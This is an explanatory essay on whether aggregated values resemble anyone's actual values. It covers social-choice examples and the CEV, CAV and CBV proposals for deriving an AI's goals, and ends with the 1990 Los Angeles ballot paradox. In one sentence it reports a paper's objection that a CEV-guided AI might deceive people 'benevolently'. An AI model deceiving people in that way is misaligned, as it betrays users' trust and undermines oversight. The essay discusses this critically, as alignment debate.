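# Would a coherent compromise between people's values be close to anyone's actual values?

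## What it means for a combined value set to be near someone's

Value aggregation means combining many people's values into one set. Social choice theory studies the rules for doing this, mostly for votes and rankings. The uses range from referendums to artificial intelligence. In 2010, the researcher Ben Goertzel proposed that an AI should work from a consistent set of values that is similar, on average, to the ones people now hold. A combined set may or may not resemble any actual person's values.

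*Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voter*, by Endriss and Grandi, gives an example with 41 voters and three yes/no questions. The questions could be whether a town should build a library, a pool and a bus station.

| | Library | Pool | Bus station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 voters | no | yes | yes |
| 10 voters | yes | no | yes |
| 11 voters | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (21 of 41) | yes (31 of 41) | yes (30 of 41) |

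Each project has a majority, so the town votes for all three, though none of the 41 voters wanted all three. Each voter disagrees with the outcome on exactly one project, while two voters from different groups disagree with each other on two, so each voter is closer to the compromise than to anyone outside their own group.

### Value sets as points

A value set is a person's positions on a list of evaluative questions. If the questions are yes-or-no, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the twenty voters in the top row are at (0, 1, 1), one of the eight corners of a cube. If the answers are matters of degree, such as how much a gain in twenty years should count relative to a gain now, each question is an axis and a value set can be anywhere along it. An aggregate is another point in the same space, computed by some rule from the value sets of the whole population.

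Each added yes/no question doubles the number of possible value sets, so twenty questions allow 1,048,576 and thirty-three allow more than there are people on Earth. Suppose that 60% of people take the majority side on each of twenty questions, and that answers to different questions are independent. Then about one person in 27,000 holds the whole majority set, and the typical person departs from it on eight questions. Real opinions are less scattered, because people who agree on one question tend to agree on others. The total number of questions therefore matters less than how many of them are independent.

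The usual distance for yes/no questions is the Hamming distance, the number of questions on which two value sets differ, so (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are 2 apart. For graded questions, the distance can be the sum of the gaps on each question or the straight-line distance. The nearest-member distance is the distance from the aggregate to the closest value set that someone actually holds, and the average distance is the aggregate's mean distance to everyone's value sets. In the town, both are 1.

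Counting differences this way gives every question the same importance. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, doubts that this is the best choice, since some questions bear logically on many others and some on none. The questions can be given different weights, but the majority's answers will still have the smallest total distance to everyone's. Bhattacharya and Gravel (2021) proved this in *Is the preference of the majority representative?* for preferences between pairs of options, with any positive weights on the pairs. It also holds for yes/no questions, because the total distance is the sum of the distances on each question, and the majority answer makes each of those as small as possible.

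However, the weights have to be the same for everyone. Suppose the eleven voters against the bus station live where it would be built, and the other thirty only mildly favour it. No common weight can show that the issue matters more to the eleven than to the thirty. Some commitments also can't be traded against others at any weight. A pacifist who gets her way on nineteen questions out of twenty, but loses on whether to go to war, is at a Hamming distance of only 1 from the outcome.

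### Four claims that "near" can express

Calling a compromise close to people's values could mean that someone holds exactly that set of values, that someone holds a similar set, that most people hold similar sets, or that most people would accept it. The average distance between people's sets and the compromise is a rough guide to whether most people's sets are similar to it. Whether people would accept it depends on each person's acceptance range, the set of outcomes they would accept, which may be much wider than the one outcome they favour.

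An exact match is also a close one, and if most people are close to the combined set, then somebody is. Otherwise, one of these claims can easily be true without another. For example, when opinion is split into two camps, few people may hold views near the middle. Suppose 101 people answer eight yes/no questions. Fifty say yes to only the first four, fifty say yes to only the last four, and one says no to everything. Every question fails by 51 to 50, so the majority set exactly matches that one person's answers and differs from everyone else's on half the questions.

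Another example from Endriss and Grandi has 23 voters and five questions, which could again be projects. Ten voters want only projects 2 and 3, ten want only 4 and 5, two want only project 1, and one wants everything except project 1. Majority voting rejects all five. The closest voters to this result are the two who want only project 1, at a distance of 1, but they disagree with twenty of the other voters on three questions. Someone who reported only the distance to the nearest member would be reporting a close match with a fringe.

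An outcome close to everyone's values may not be acceptable to them either. Suppose five voters each want a different project and no others (Endriss and Grandi also use this case, for another purpose). A majority rejects each project by four to one. The outcome is at a distance of 1 from every voter, while any two voters are at a distance of 2 from each other, but no voter gets the one project they wanted. Conversely, people may accept an outcome further from their values. In the population of 101, both camps might be content with an outcome that differs from their own position on four questions, if they mainly feared the other camp's programme.

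### Mean, median and majority

Suppose a committee of five has to set the school-leaving age, and the members favour 14, 15, 16, 18 and 18. The mean is 16.2, which nobody favours. The median, or middle value, is 16, which one member favours. The mode, or most common answer, is 18.

The mean, median and mode are each the best compromise under some measure of distance. The mean, as Bhattacharya and Gravel recall from statistics, minimises the sum of squared differences, so people far from the rest have a large effect on it. The median minimises the sum of absolute differences. The mode minimises the sum of distances when the distance between two values is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are not. Choosing among these rules is therefore largely a choice about what "near" means.

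On yes/no questions, the median of the 0s and 1s is the majority position. Issue-by-issue majority takes that position on each question separately. If every combination of answers is allowed, no value set has a smaller average Hamming distance than the result. The mean instead gives the share of voters in favour on each question. For the town it is about (0.51, 0.76, 0.73), which no one could return as a yes/no ballot, but unlike the majority position it reflects the fact that the library passed by a single vote.

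One could also judge a value set by its distance from the person farthest from it, instead of by its total distance from everyone. Amanatidis, Barrot and colleagues (2015) compare issue-by-issue majority with a "minimax" rule, which selects the set whose largest distance to any voter is smallest. If ninety-nine people answer yes to two questions and one person answers no to both, the minimax result is yes to one and no to the other. That set differs from each person's answers on only one question, but nobody holds it, even though ninety-nine of the hundred people agree completely.

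### One question, and then two

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black described a situation in which the majority's choice must be a real person's position. The options lie along a single line, as school-leaving ages do, and everyone's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite and likes the options on each side of it less the further away they are. With an odd number of voters, the median person's favourite then beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

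Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, reconstructs the short proof. In a vote between the median favourite and any lower option, the median person prefers her own favourite. So does everyone with a higher favourite, because the lower option is further from theirs in the same direction. Together they are more than half the voters. By the same argument, the median favourite beats any higher option. With an even number of voters, the two middle favourites can tie, and a chair has to decide.

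On a single question, the compromise is guaranteed to match someone's view exactly, but not to be close to most people's. If fifty people favour 14, fifty favour 18 and one favours 16, then 16 wins, and the other hundred people are each two years away from it. Vlek notes that the shape of the preference curves has no influence on the result, so how strongly people feel doesn't affect it.

The guarantee no longer holds when there is a second question. Suppose three people must settle two graded questions at once, their favourite answers form a triangle on a map, and each prefers whichever proposal is nearer their own favourite. No point lies on all three lines through the triangle's sides, so any proposal is off at least one of them. Moving the proposal straight towards that line brings it nearer to the favourites of the two people at the ends of that side. They outvote the third, so every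 proposal loses to some other one.

Charles Plott worked out the conditions for avoiding this in 1967. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended his result to very large electorates. For a point to be unbeatable, the voters who want to move it in any given range of directions must exactly balance those who want to move it the opposite way. Hardly any real distribution of opinion is that symmetrical. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979), a follow-up to a 1976 paper, proved that with several dimensions a chain of majority votes can in general lead from almost any point to almost any other.

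Feld, Grofman and Miller found strong pulls towards the middle in such voting, and expect plausible procedures to end up in the central area. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which the mean voter's favourite cannot be beaten if a challenger needs 64% of the vote. These results are reassuring about stability, but less useful for judging whether anyone's values are near the compromise. The mean voter is a calculated figure, and when people are split into two camps, few of them are in the central area.

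Taking the median on each question separately always gives an answer, but the answer depends on how the issue is split into questions. Suppose Ann wants to spend 1 million on schools and 1 million on roads, Ben wants 3 and 2, and Cleo wants 2 and 4. The medians are 2 million for schools and 2 million for roads. If the questions are instead the total budget and how much more schools should get than roads, the medians are 5 million and 0, which gives 2.5 million each. The three people's preferences are the same in both cases, and none of them wanted either budget.

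### Coherence

An aggregate is coherent if its positions satisfy the constraints that link them. These constraints may be logical, like those between a court's findings and its verdict, or they may come from a budget or the need to keep later choices consistent with earlier ones. Slavkovik also requires a position on every question, so an aggregate can't leave the difficult ones open.

A combined value set can be close to the voters' values and still be incoherent. If the town can afford only two of its three projects, the majority has asked for all three, even though each of the 41 voters asked for something affordable. The same problem arises with preferences between options. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even when each voter ranks the three in a consistent order. Bhattacharya and Gravel's theorem also holds in that case, so the circular set of preferences has the smallest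 total distance to the voters, although no one could act on it consistently.

Requiring coherence can increase the average distance between the aggregate and the population. Endriss and Grandi prove that tightening the constraints never brings the best available aggregate closer to the population, because there are fewer sets to choose from. In the town, the best affordable outcome is the pool and the bus station, which raises the total distance to the voters from 41 to 42. Although this outcome is slightly further from the population as a whole, it is exactly what twenty voters wanted. The other 21 voters went from one disagreement to two.

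If every member of the population is coherent, any position that somebody holds already satisfies the constraints, so requiring coherence can change the majority set only when nobody holds it. Endriss and Grandi assume coherent members throughout, and Slavkovik treats them as the normal case. But real people are often inconsistent, especially over a long list of questions. If everyone contradicts themselves somewhere, any coherent aggregate will differ from every person on at least one question, however well the rule works and however much people agree.

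## Three proposals to derive an AI's goals from everyone's values

If people build an AI far more capable than themselves, someone has to decide what it should aim for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that its programmers shouldn't write down their own moral principles, because any short list would omit most of what people care about and because the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that the AI work out what humanity as a whole would want. Ben Goertzel responded in 2010 with coherent aggregated volition (CAV), which he and Joel Pitt revised in 2012 as coherent blended volition (CBV).

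The three proposals differ over whose values the aggregate should be near. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from what people would want after much more learning and reflection, coherent aggregated volition (CAV) from what they want now, and coherent blended volition (CBV) from what they can agree to. Nobody has carried out any of them on a real population, so they help clarify how to measure "near" and what coherence requires, but provide little evidence of how clustered people's opinions are.

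### Coherent extrapolated volition

In Yudkowsky's first example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend would give him box B. Fred's "volition" is what he would choose if he knew the facts, and extrapolating it means predicting that choice. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and offers a principled reason, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the murder.

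CEV extends this to everyone. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they diverge.

Yudkowsky uses three rough quantities to describe an extrapolation. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's future wishes are. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as with someone who wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person today. At a short distance, they would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument. At a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible.

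Unlike the distances in the previous section, this one runs from a person to their own extrapolated self, and it doesn't depend on how many of their answers change. News of a cheap vaccine might change someone's mind about thirty items in a health budget and the distance would still be short, but a single change they could never understand would make it long. Calling the distance short is a claim about what falls within someone's acceptance range once they have heard the reasons.

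Yudkowsky uses "coherence" mostly to mean agreement between people. Coherence increases when more people share a wish or feel it more strongly, and decreases when others oppose it, though muddled opposition counts for less. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. CEV can therefore reject the majority's answer to a question, and its result can be farther from people's extrapolated values, in average Hamming distance, than the result of issue-by-issue majority.

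He also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. But later in the same essay, he instead treated these rules as features of a pleasant society that people might choose, and wanted a strong enough agreement to be able to rewrite the starting procedure entirely. He worried that a rule requiring compromise would be almost impossible to remove if removing it also required a compromise.

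Yudkowsky thinks extrapolation would resolve many disputes by correcting the factual mistakes or poor reasoning behind them. He also argues that hatreds tend to cancel out, because Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while the goodwill of someone like Gandhi towards everyone adds to other people's goodwill. If that is right, the aggregate contains the goodwill and none of the hatreds. In a population where nearly everyone hates some other group, the person closest to the aggregate would be a rare person like Gandhi, and most people would differ from it on something they feel strongly about.

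There may still be no agreement. Yudkowsky accepts "humanity doesn't want anything in this sense" as a possible answer and forbids the AI to force a different one. The programmers may vary how far they extrapolate and try a second order of evaluation, but they can't try dozens of definitions until they like the result. He admits that if 80% of extrapolated humanity formed one selfish bloc, it might disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to rule this out in advance because the programmers would then be choosing the outcome. The remaining safeguard is a possible "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it.

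Yudkowsky expected that the resulting values might not be anyone's. The AI would look for something good enough across a range of predicted wishes, and its choice "may not correspond to the best decision of any individual". He also didn't expect the result to closely resemble present values. Much of America in 2000 would have appalled Americans of 1800, including many abolitionists, and he thought that even a good future was certain to contain something that would horrify people today. He claimed no moral authority for CEV, even if closeness to people's values might confer some, and said that he wouldn't have to change his own opinions if it disagreed with him.

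### Coherent aggregated volition

Goertzel (2010) disliked the idea of an AI overruling Fred in the name of a wiser Fred. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* retells the murder story with a marriage instead. Fred wants to marry Susie, partly because she reminds him of his mother, and a more self-aware Fred would be disgusted by this. By the same reasoning as before, the marriage isn't part of Fred's volition. Goertzel thought most people would be very wary of a machine that told them so. He added that an inconsistent person has many possible future selves, and that the answer may depend on how one averages them.

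CAV takes people's values as they are. It first describes a person's goals and beliefs together as a "gobs", short for "goal and belief set". It includes beliefs because the meaning of a goal depends on them. Two people who want safe streets may want very different things if they disagree about what makes streets safe. A gobs can contain contradictions, and a person can hold several of them to different degrees, so one person's values may be spread over several points in the space of value sets.

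The proposal next needs a metric, a rule that gives the distance between any two gobses. Hamming distance is a simple example. People may disagree about the metric too, since two religious doctrines that look almost identical to an outsider may look like opposites to a believer. Goertzel expects less disagreement about metrics than about goals and beliefs. He suggests finding a compact metric that is similar on average to the ones people use. Comparing metrics requires a further metric, and he assumes a default for this.

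CAV then searches for a single gobs that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the gobses in the population, and the evidence for its beliefs. Only average similarity directly rewards closeness to people, and each of the other three can reduce that closeness. The evidence criterion can remove a false belief that everyone shares. Compactness favours a few general principles over the many exceptions in most people's values.

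In the town that could afford only two of its three projects, consistency conflicts with similarity because the best affordable outcome was slightly further from the voters' views than building everything. Each outcome is better than the other on one criterion, so both are Pareto optima, meaning that no available outcome improves on them on one criterion without being worse on the other. Choosing between them with CAV requires deciding how much similarity to give up for more consistency.

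Goertzel leaves that open, along with how to average (including which exponent to use), how to measure compactness and evidence, which logic should define consistency, and which search algorithm to run. He regards this freedom as an advantage, and suspects that CEV would have just as many parameters if someone wrote it out as precisely. This makes CAV a family of procedures, and different groups could argue for different settings. But CAV by itself guarantees very little about how close the result is to anyone's actual values. With a small enough weight on similarity, it could select a compact, well-evidenced set of values that resembles nobody's.

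Goertzel concedes that starting from present values also has a drawback, since CAV would probably inherit more of humanity's bad traits than CEV would. He considers counting only the values people show in a reflective frame of mind, to exclude rage and mania, but this involves far less reflection than CEV does. He would rather have an AI that summarises humanity and changes along with it than one that skips to the predicted end of humanity's growth.

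### Repairing contradictions one at a time

Goertzel allows that CEV might arrive at a good solution to the CAV problem. But he thinks it might also fail to converge, or end "very far from any of the gobses in the population" even when a reasonably good CAV solution exists. In the latter case, the nearest-member distance would be large, and a different method could have avoided this.

He draws a parallel with some experiments on PLN, a probabilistic reasoning system. He began with an inconsistent set of beliefs and repeatedly replaced one belief with another that was more consistent with the rest. Sometimes the final set was very different from the original, even though a consistent set existed fairly close to the original.

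Suppose each of six principles implies the next, and someone accepts the first but rejects the other five. They could remove the contradiction by giving up the first. But if they keep it and accept what follows from it, they must accept the other five too, which changes five of their six answers.

The experiments are very weak evidence about CEV. Goertzel describes them in a few sentences, without giving data, the number of trials or how often the result he says happened "sometimes" occurred. He judged similarity by common sense and reported no measured distance. Each experiment also concerned one set of beliefs, while CEV would have to combine the values of billions of people. And CEV is a prediction of how people would change as they learned and reflected, which may not resemble replacing beliefs one by one. Goertzel says the two aren't exactly the same. At most, the experiments show that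 local repairs can miss a nearby consistent set, which the six principles already show.

The nearby set also may not be the better one. If the first principle is that suffering is bad whoever feels it, and the later ones concern the treatment of animals, the person might prefer to make all five changes, whereas going by similarity alone would mean giving up the only principle they accepted. A supporter of CEV would care which repair the person would endorse after thinking about it, and not much about how many answers changed.

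### Similar relative to what?

In the comments below Goertzel's post, a reader named Ed Porter doubted that anyone could aggregate the wishes of such a quarrelsome society. Goertzel replied that the sets of goals and beliefs common among humans are very similar to each other compared with all the other possible sets.

That is plausible, but it depends on the comparison. If everyone gives the same answer to 980 of a thousand yes/no questions, such as whether to turn the planet into paperclips, and the other twenty divide people 60 to 40, as in the earlier example, then the typical person departs from the majority set on eight. Two people will differ on about ten questions on average, while two value sets drawn at random from all the possible ones would differ on about 500. The eight departures are 0.8% of all the questions but 40% of the disputed ones. Adding undisputed questions could make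 the first percentage arbitrarily small without bringing anyone closer on the disputed twenty.

For someone worried about an AI with arbitrary goals, the 980 questions are the important ones, and almost any human value set would be a great improvement. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of CEV, makes a similar distinction. After reflection, nearly everyone might still object to being turned into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the paperclip outcome without interfering in the choice of toppings. This helps when people can act on different answers to a disputed question, but not when one answer has to apply to everyone, as with whether to go to war.

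### Ten people and ten principles

Suppose ten people vote on ten principles, and each person rejects a different one and accepts the other nine. Every principle passes by nine votes to one, so the aggregate accepts all ten. Nobody holds that set of values, but as in the town, it differs from each person's values on only one principle, while any two people differ on two.

Compactness would also favour this result, since "accept all ten" is a shorter description than "accept all except the seventh", but consistency may not. Suppose any nine of the principles are consistent with each other but all ten together are not. A coherent aggregate must then reject at least one principle, and the best available choice is to reject only one, which gives exactly the set that one member of the group accepts. The distance to the nearest member falls from 1 to 0, but the average distance rises from 1 to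 1.8, because the other nine people are now two principles away. There are ten such sets, and the votes give no reason to prefer one over another.

The result also depends on each person having only one unusual view. Suppose the ten people sit in a circle and each rejects four consecutive principles, starting one principle further along than the person before. The aggregate still accepts every principle, now by six votes to four. But it differs from each person on four principles, while neighbours differ from each other on only two. People who share many objections with their neighbours can therefore be much closer to them than to the compromise.

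Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, give the example of Bob Jones, who often has a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. CEV would leave the desire out because of Bob's aspiration. CAV would leave it out because it is presumably uncommon and doesn't belong in the most compact and consistent model of human values. If everyone had a different odd desire like this, CAV could remove them all and produce a set of values that nobody holds but that is close to everyone's.

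The two methods give different results if the desire is common. If most people wanted to kill Martians but wished they didn't, CEV would still leave the killing out, while CAV's similarity criterion would favour keeping it. Rarity is also a poor test of whether a value is bad. The early opponents of slavery were a small minority in many places, and a procedure that removed uncommon values would have removed theirs. Porter made a related point in 2010, that a desire very important to a minority should sometimes outweigh a weaker desire of the majority. Goertzel agreed that such details mattered and left them for a fuller account of CAV.

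### From averaging to blending

By 2012 Goertzel and Pitt thought the word "aggregated" was misleading people into reading CAV as an average of different views, so they renamed the core idea coherent blended volition. The word "blend" comes from Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner's work on creativity, in which people form a new concept by selecting important parts of existing ones and combining them into something with its own character. A good blend resembles each of its sources but can also contain ideas found in none of them.

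Unlike CAV, Goertzel and Pitt's CBV requires the people involved to agree that the blend of values includes enough of the essentials of their own views. The test becomes whether people accept the blend, rather than how similar it is to their values. The pacifist who loses only on whether to go to war can therefore object that the outcome leaves out what matters most to her, however small her Hamming distance from it.

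The procedure also differs, because people would do the blending themselves, in discussions with those they disagree with, supported by internet tools and perhaps an AI moderator. Goertzel and Pitt model this on a method described by Adam Kahane, which people used during the peaceful end of apartheid in South Africa. Participants with opposed views work through possible futures together in detail. This is meant to build trust and move the discussion from abstract positions to concrete situations, where they may think of new combinations of ideas. Later public consultations have also been said to blend opinions.

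Goertzel and Pitt are unclear about how much agreement CBV requires. They ask the parties to agree "to some extent" in one place, but elsewhere they say that everybody has to agree that the blend captures enough of their view. A summary on the forum LessWrong follows the stronger reading, describing the result as one with which no human would disagree. On that reading, a single person can block any blend. If two groups give opposite answers to a question and each regards its own answer as essential, no blend will satisfy both, however long they talk.

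Discussion can also change people's values. If participants end up close to the blend because they have moved towards it, the blend may still be far from their original values. CEV has the same ambiguity about which values to measure from, but it only predicts the change, whereas in CBV real people go through it and can at least report whether they still recognise their values afterwards.

Goertzel and Pitt also criticise CEV for assuming that humanity's extrapolated wishes will converge. They argue that people of similar intelligence can have very different ethics because they have had different experiences in a different order and absorbed different assumptions in childhood. This is a good reason to doubt convergence, but the criticism is only partly fair, since Yudkowsky allowed for the possibility that wishes wouldn't converge and wanted the attempt to fail safely if they didn't.

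### Later arguments about convergence

The main dispute over CEV is still whether reflection would bring people's values together. If it did, the aggregate would be near everyone's extrapolated values under almost any measure, and the choice of aggregation rule would hardly matter. Otherwise, combining extrapolated values would raise all the same problems as combining present ones.

Some recent defences concern individuals. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, an essay by Habryka, argues that even the extrapolated wishes of a man who has done terrible things may be tolerable. If so, people's values might be much closer after reflection than their conduct suggests. But this depends on how the values are extrapolated. A procedure that uses only the psychology all humans share will give similar results for everyone because it discards their differences at the start. One that works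 out how a particular person's commitments would develop may preserve those differences or even enlarge them.

*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes two ways people might reach a very good future. Most people with power might come to the same accurate moral view and act on it, or groups with different views might bargain. Bargaining can produce an outcome that every group accepts without bringing their values closer together.

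Other researchers don't think there is a single endpoint. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) rejects the assumption that a coherent set of values lies beneath human disagreement, and focuses instead on how people can live together. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise doesn't assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint, and predicts that many actors will pursue different goals. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), there is no unique, static target, because people must first decide which values should count, and values can change. If they do, an aggregate that is close to people's values today may not be close to them in twenty years.

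Supporters of CEV reply that people can agree on a procedure without agreeing on its result. Arbital gives the example of two scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. A compromise figure would satisfy neither, but both could accept an AI that weighed the evidence. Likewise, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give an atheist building an AI. They would tell him to extrapolate his own wishes and include the rest of humanity, and he would want them to do the same.

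In Yudkowsky's story, the two sides agree only on the method. The terrorists accept it because they expect everyone to come to see the truth of Islam, which the atheist doesn't expect. At least one side is wrong about the result, so their agreement beforehand is no evidence that the result will be close to their values, or that they would accept it once they saw it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) interprets the story differently, as one in which the two sides discover that they share a single extrapolated volition, and doesn't find that idea very useful.

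One response is to fix some requirements regardless of what people want. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that a CEV-guided AI would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity approved of benevolent deception. The paper proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, with room for different values above it. This minimum works like an added coherence constraint. Endriss and Grandi's result implies that it can't bring the best available aggregate closer to the population, and if people really did approve of some deception, it would move the aggregate further away, which the paper accepts.

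Thomas Cederborg pointed out a danger in a bargaining proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Delegates for different views negotiate, and if they fail, one of them, drawn at random, decides everything. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is a hundred times as bad as the best future is good. If negotiations fail, the other 99% face a 1% chance of −100 and at best a 99% chance of +1, so their expected value is at most −0.01. They would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for not creating the hell. So everyone could accept a bargain that matches the wishes of a tiny minority and is very far from what the rest want.

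Nobody knows how many people would be like this after reflection. A commenter on the post *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* guesses that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, though sadism in ordinary life is much less extreme than wanting a hell for everyone. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg that negotiations shouldn't start from a random dictator. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

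## The 1990 California ballot and the winning combination nobody chose

CEV and its successors are only proposals, but any ballot with several yes/no questions uses issue-by-issue majority. In November 1990, Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions on issues such as education, health care, the environment and term limits. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker studied images of about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County. Election returns normally give only the totals for each proposition, but the images showed how each person voted on all 28.

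In the county, 11 propositions passed and 17 failed, but none of the 1.8 million voters had voted yes on exactly those 11 and no on the other 17. *The paradox of multiple elections* (1998) reported this result, and its title is now the usual name for results of this kind. The county's combination never became law, because some propositions that passed there failed statewide and some that failed there passed statewide, but it is still the aggregate result for the county's voters.

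Every combination of results on the propositions was logically possible, so the case offers little evidence about coherence. It is mainly a test of how the number of independent questions and the clustering of opinion affect closeness, and the answer again depends on how closeness is measured.

### The paradox with three voters

In Brams and colleagues' smallest example, three voters choose a president, a senator and a representative. Each votes for two Democrats and one Republican, and each chooses the Republican for a different office. Democrats win each office by two votes to one, though nobody voted for three Democrats. As in the town with the library, each voter is at a distance of 1 from the result.

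With only two questions, the winning combination must be one that somebody chose, provided everyone answers both. More than half the voters are on the winning side of each question, so the two groups must overlap. With more questions, somebody is certain to match every result only if the losing shares add up to less than 100%. If the majorities are all the same size, each has to exceed two thirds for three questions and 96.4% for 28.

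The result can also be the reverse of the most popular ballot. In another of their examples, eleven voters fill four offices. Eight vote for three Democrats and one Republican, with two of these eight choosing the Republican for each office. The other three vote for four Republicans. Democrats win every office by six votes to five, even though nobody votes for four Democrats and more voters choose four Republicans than any other combination.

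### How surprising the result was

But Brams and colleagues call it "no great surprise" that the winning combination got no votes, because 28 yes/no questions allow 268 million combinations. With fewer than 2 million voters, more than 99% of those combinations were bound to get no votes.

Counting the possible combinations makes an exact match look less likely than it was, because the winning combination has the more popular answer to every question. If voters' answers to different questions are independent, it is the most likely combination.

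Suppose every result has a 60% majority, everyone answers every question, and the answers are independent. The chance that a given voter matches all 28 results is then 0.6 to the 28th power, or about one in 1.6 million. Among 1.8 million voters, about one would match, with a one in three chance that nobody would. About 22 voters would match at least 27 results. On these assumptions, the nearest-member distance would be 0 or 1, and the absence of an exact match would be mostly due to chance. The study counted only exact matches, so it can't confirm this.

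Abstention made a match less likely. Between 7.1% and 16.3% of voters left each proposition blank, and a voter who skipped even one could not match the winning combination. *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, a companion paper by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, puts the average at 11.4%. If blanks were also independent, only about 3% of voters would answer every proposition, and the expected number of exact matches would fall from about 1 to about 0.04. The true effect was probably smaller, because blanks came in clusters. The most common ballot, cast by 1.75% of voters, left all 28 propositions blank.

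### From 28 questions to a thousand

We can extend the same calculation to all 8 billion people alive and to longer lists of questions. It still assumes independent answers and 60% majorities, so it describes an imaginary population.

| Number of questions | Typical person agrees with the majority on | Chance of agreeing on all | Closest of 8 billion people agrees on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 17 | 1 in 1.6 million | 28 |
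| 45 | 27 | 1 in 10 billion | 44 or 45 |
| 100 | 60 | 1 in 15 billion trillion | about 89 |
| 1,000 | 600 | effectively none | about 700 |

With 45 questions, roughly one person on Earth agrees with the majority on all of them. With more questions, probably nobody does, and the closest person disagrees with the majority on more and more of them. With 1,000 questions, the number of majority answers per person has a standard deviation of about 15, so nearly everyone agrees with the majority on between 550 and 650. Of 8 billion people, the person who agrees with the majority most is only a little over six standard deviations above the average, and still disagrees on about 300 questions. Graded traits, such as bodily measurements, follow a similar pattern.

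As questions are added, the person closest to the compromise agrees with it on a smaller share of them, while the typical person's share stays at 60%.

No one holds anything like the whole set of values in the compromise, but almost everyone would agree with it more than with a randomly chosen person. Two people picked at random from this population agree on 520 of the 1,000 questions. Only about a thousand of the other 8 billion people are closer to a typical person's values than the compromise is.

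The number of voters who match every result depends heavily on the size of the majorities. If each of the 28 majorities had been 75%, about 570 voters in the county would have matched every result. With majorities of 55%, the expected number is about 0.1. A long list of lopsided questions can therefore have many exact matches even though a fairly short list of close questions may have none.

### Where the clusters are

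Real answers aren't independent, and those on the California ballots were far from it. On the assumptions above, the expected number of people voting no on all 28 propositions is about 0.01. In fact, 1.72% of voters did so, or about 30,000 people. The ballot that followed all the recommendations published by the *Los Angeles Times* was the fifth most common, at 0.29%.

Correlated answers reduce the number of independent questions, which makes an exact match more likely if the majority's answers coincide with what some cluster of people believes. In the extreme case, the same 60% of people form the majority on every question, and all of them hold the winning set. But if the majority's answers fall between clusters, correlation makes exact matches rarer, because fewer people hold mixed positions.

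Three of the propositions show both effects. Proposition 130 would have banned clear-cutting and borrowed $742 million to buy redwood forests. Proposition 148 would have borrowed $340 million for water projects, including storage, treatment and flood control. Proposition 149 would have borrowed $437 million for parks, beaches and other recreation. In the county, the forest and park measures passed and the water measure failed by 43.8% to 42.2%, with the rest abstaining.

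| Forests, water, parks | Expected if votes were independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no, yes (the result) | 9.9% | 5.9% |
| Yes to all three | 9.5% | 25.8% |
| No to all three | 8.0% | 25.3% |

The actual shares come from Brams and colleagues' counts, and the expected shares come from multiplying the totals for each proposition. The winning combination ranked fifth of the eight possible combinations and had less than a quarter as much support as either "yes to all" or "no to all".

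However, the water measure lost by only about 27,000 votes out of 1.67 million ballots. If about 14,000 people had switched from no to yes, the winning combination would have been "yes to all", and the share of voters who chose exactly the winning combination would have risen from 5.9% to more than a quarter. The average distance between the voters and the winning combination would barely have changed, since the actual result is closer to the voters than "yes to all" by only one disagreement for every 62 voters.

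Brams and colleagues call the actual result a "dubious" compromise. They suggest dividing each voter's single vote among all the combinations consistent with their ballot, so that a blank counts half for yes and half for no. Counted this way, "yes to all", which is essentially the mode, wins, with "no to all" close behind. That outcome would have given a quarter of the voters everything they wanted, while another quarter would have lost on all three measures instead of two. Brams and colleagues also object that the actual result is a hodgepodge because it favours the environment on two measures and goes against it on the third. But a voter could easily want forests and parks without thinking that flood control was worth $340 million, and 99,176 people voted that way.

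Their preferred reform is approval voting on whole packages, where people tick every package they find acceptable. Unlike an ordinary ballot, this would record the range of outcomes each voter would accept. Brams (1995), in *Approval Voting on Bills and Propositions*, thought that one of the two extreme packages might well have won, but said this was anything but clear. With 28 propositions there would be far too many packages to list, so somebody would have to decide which propositions belong together.

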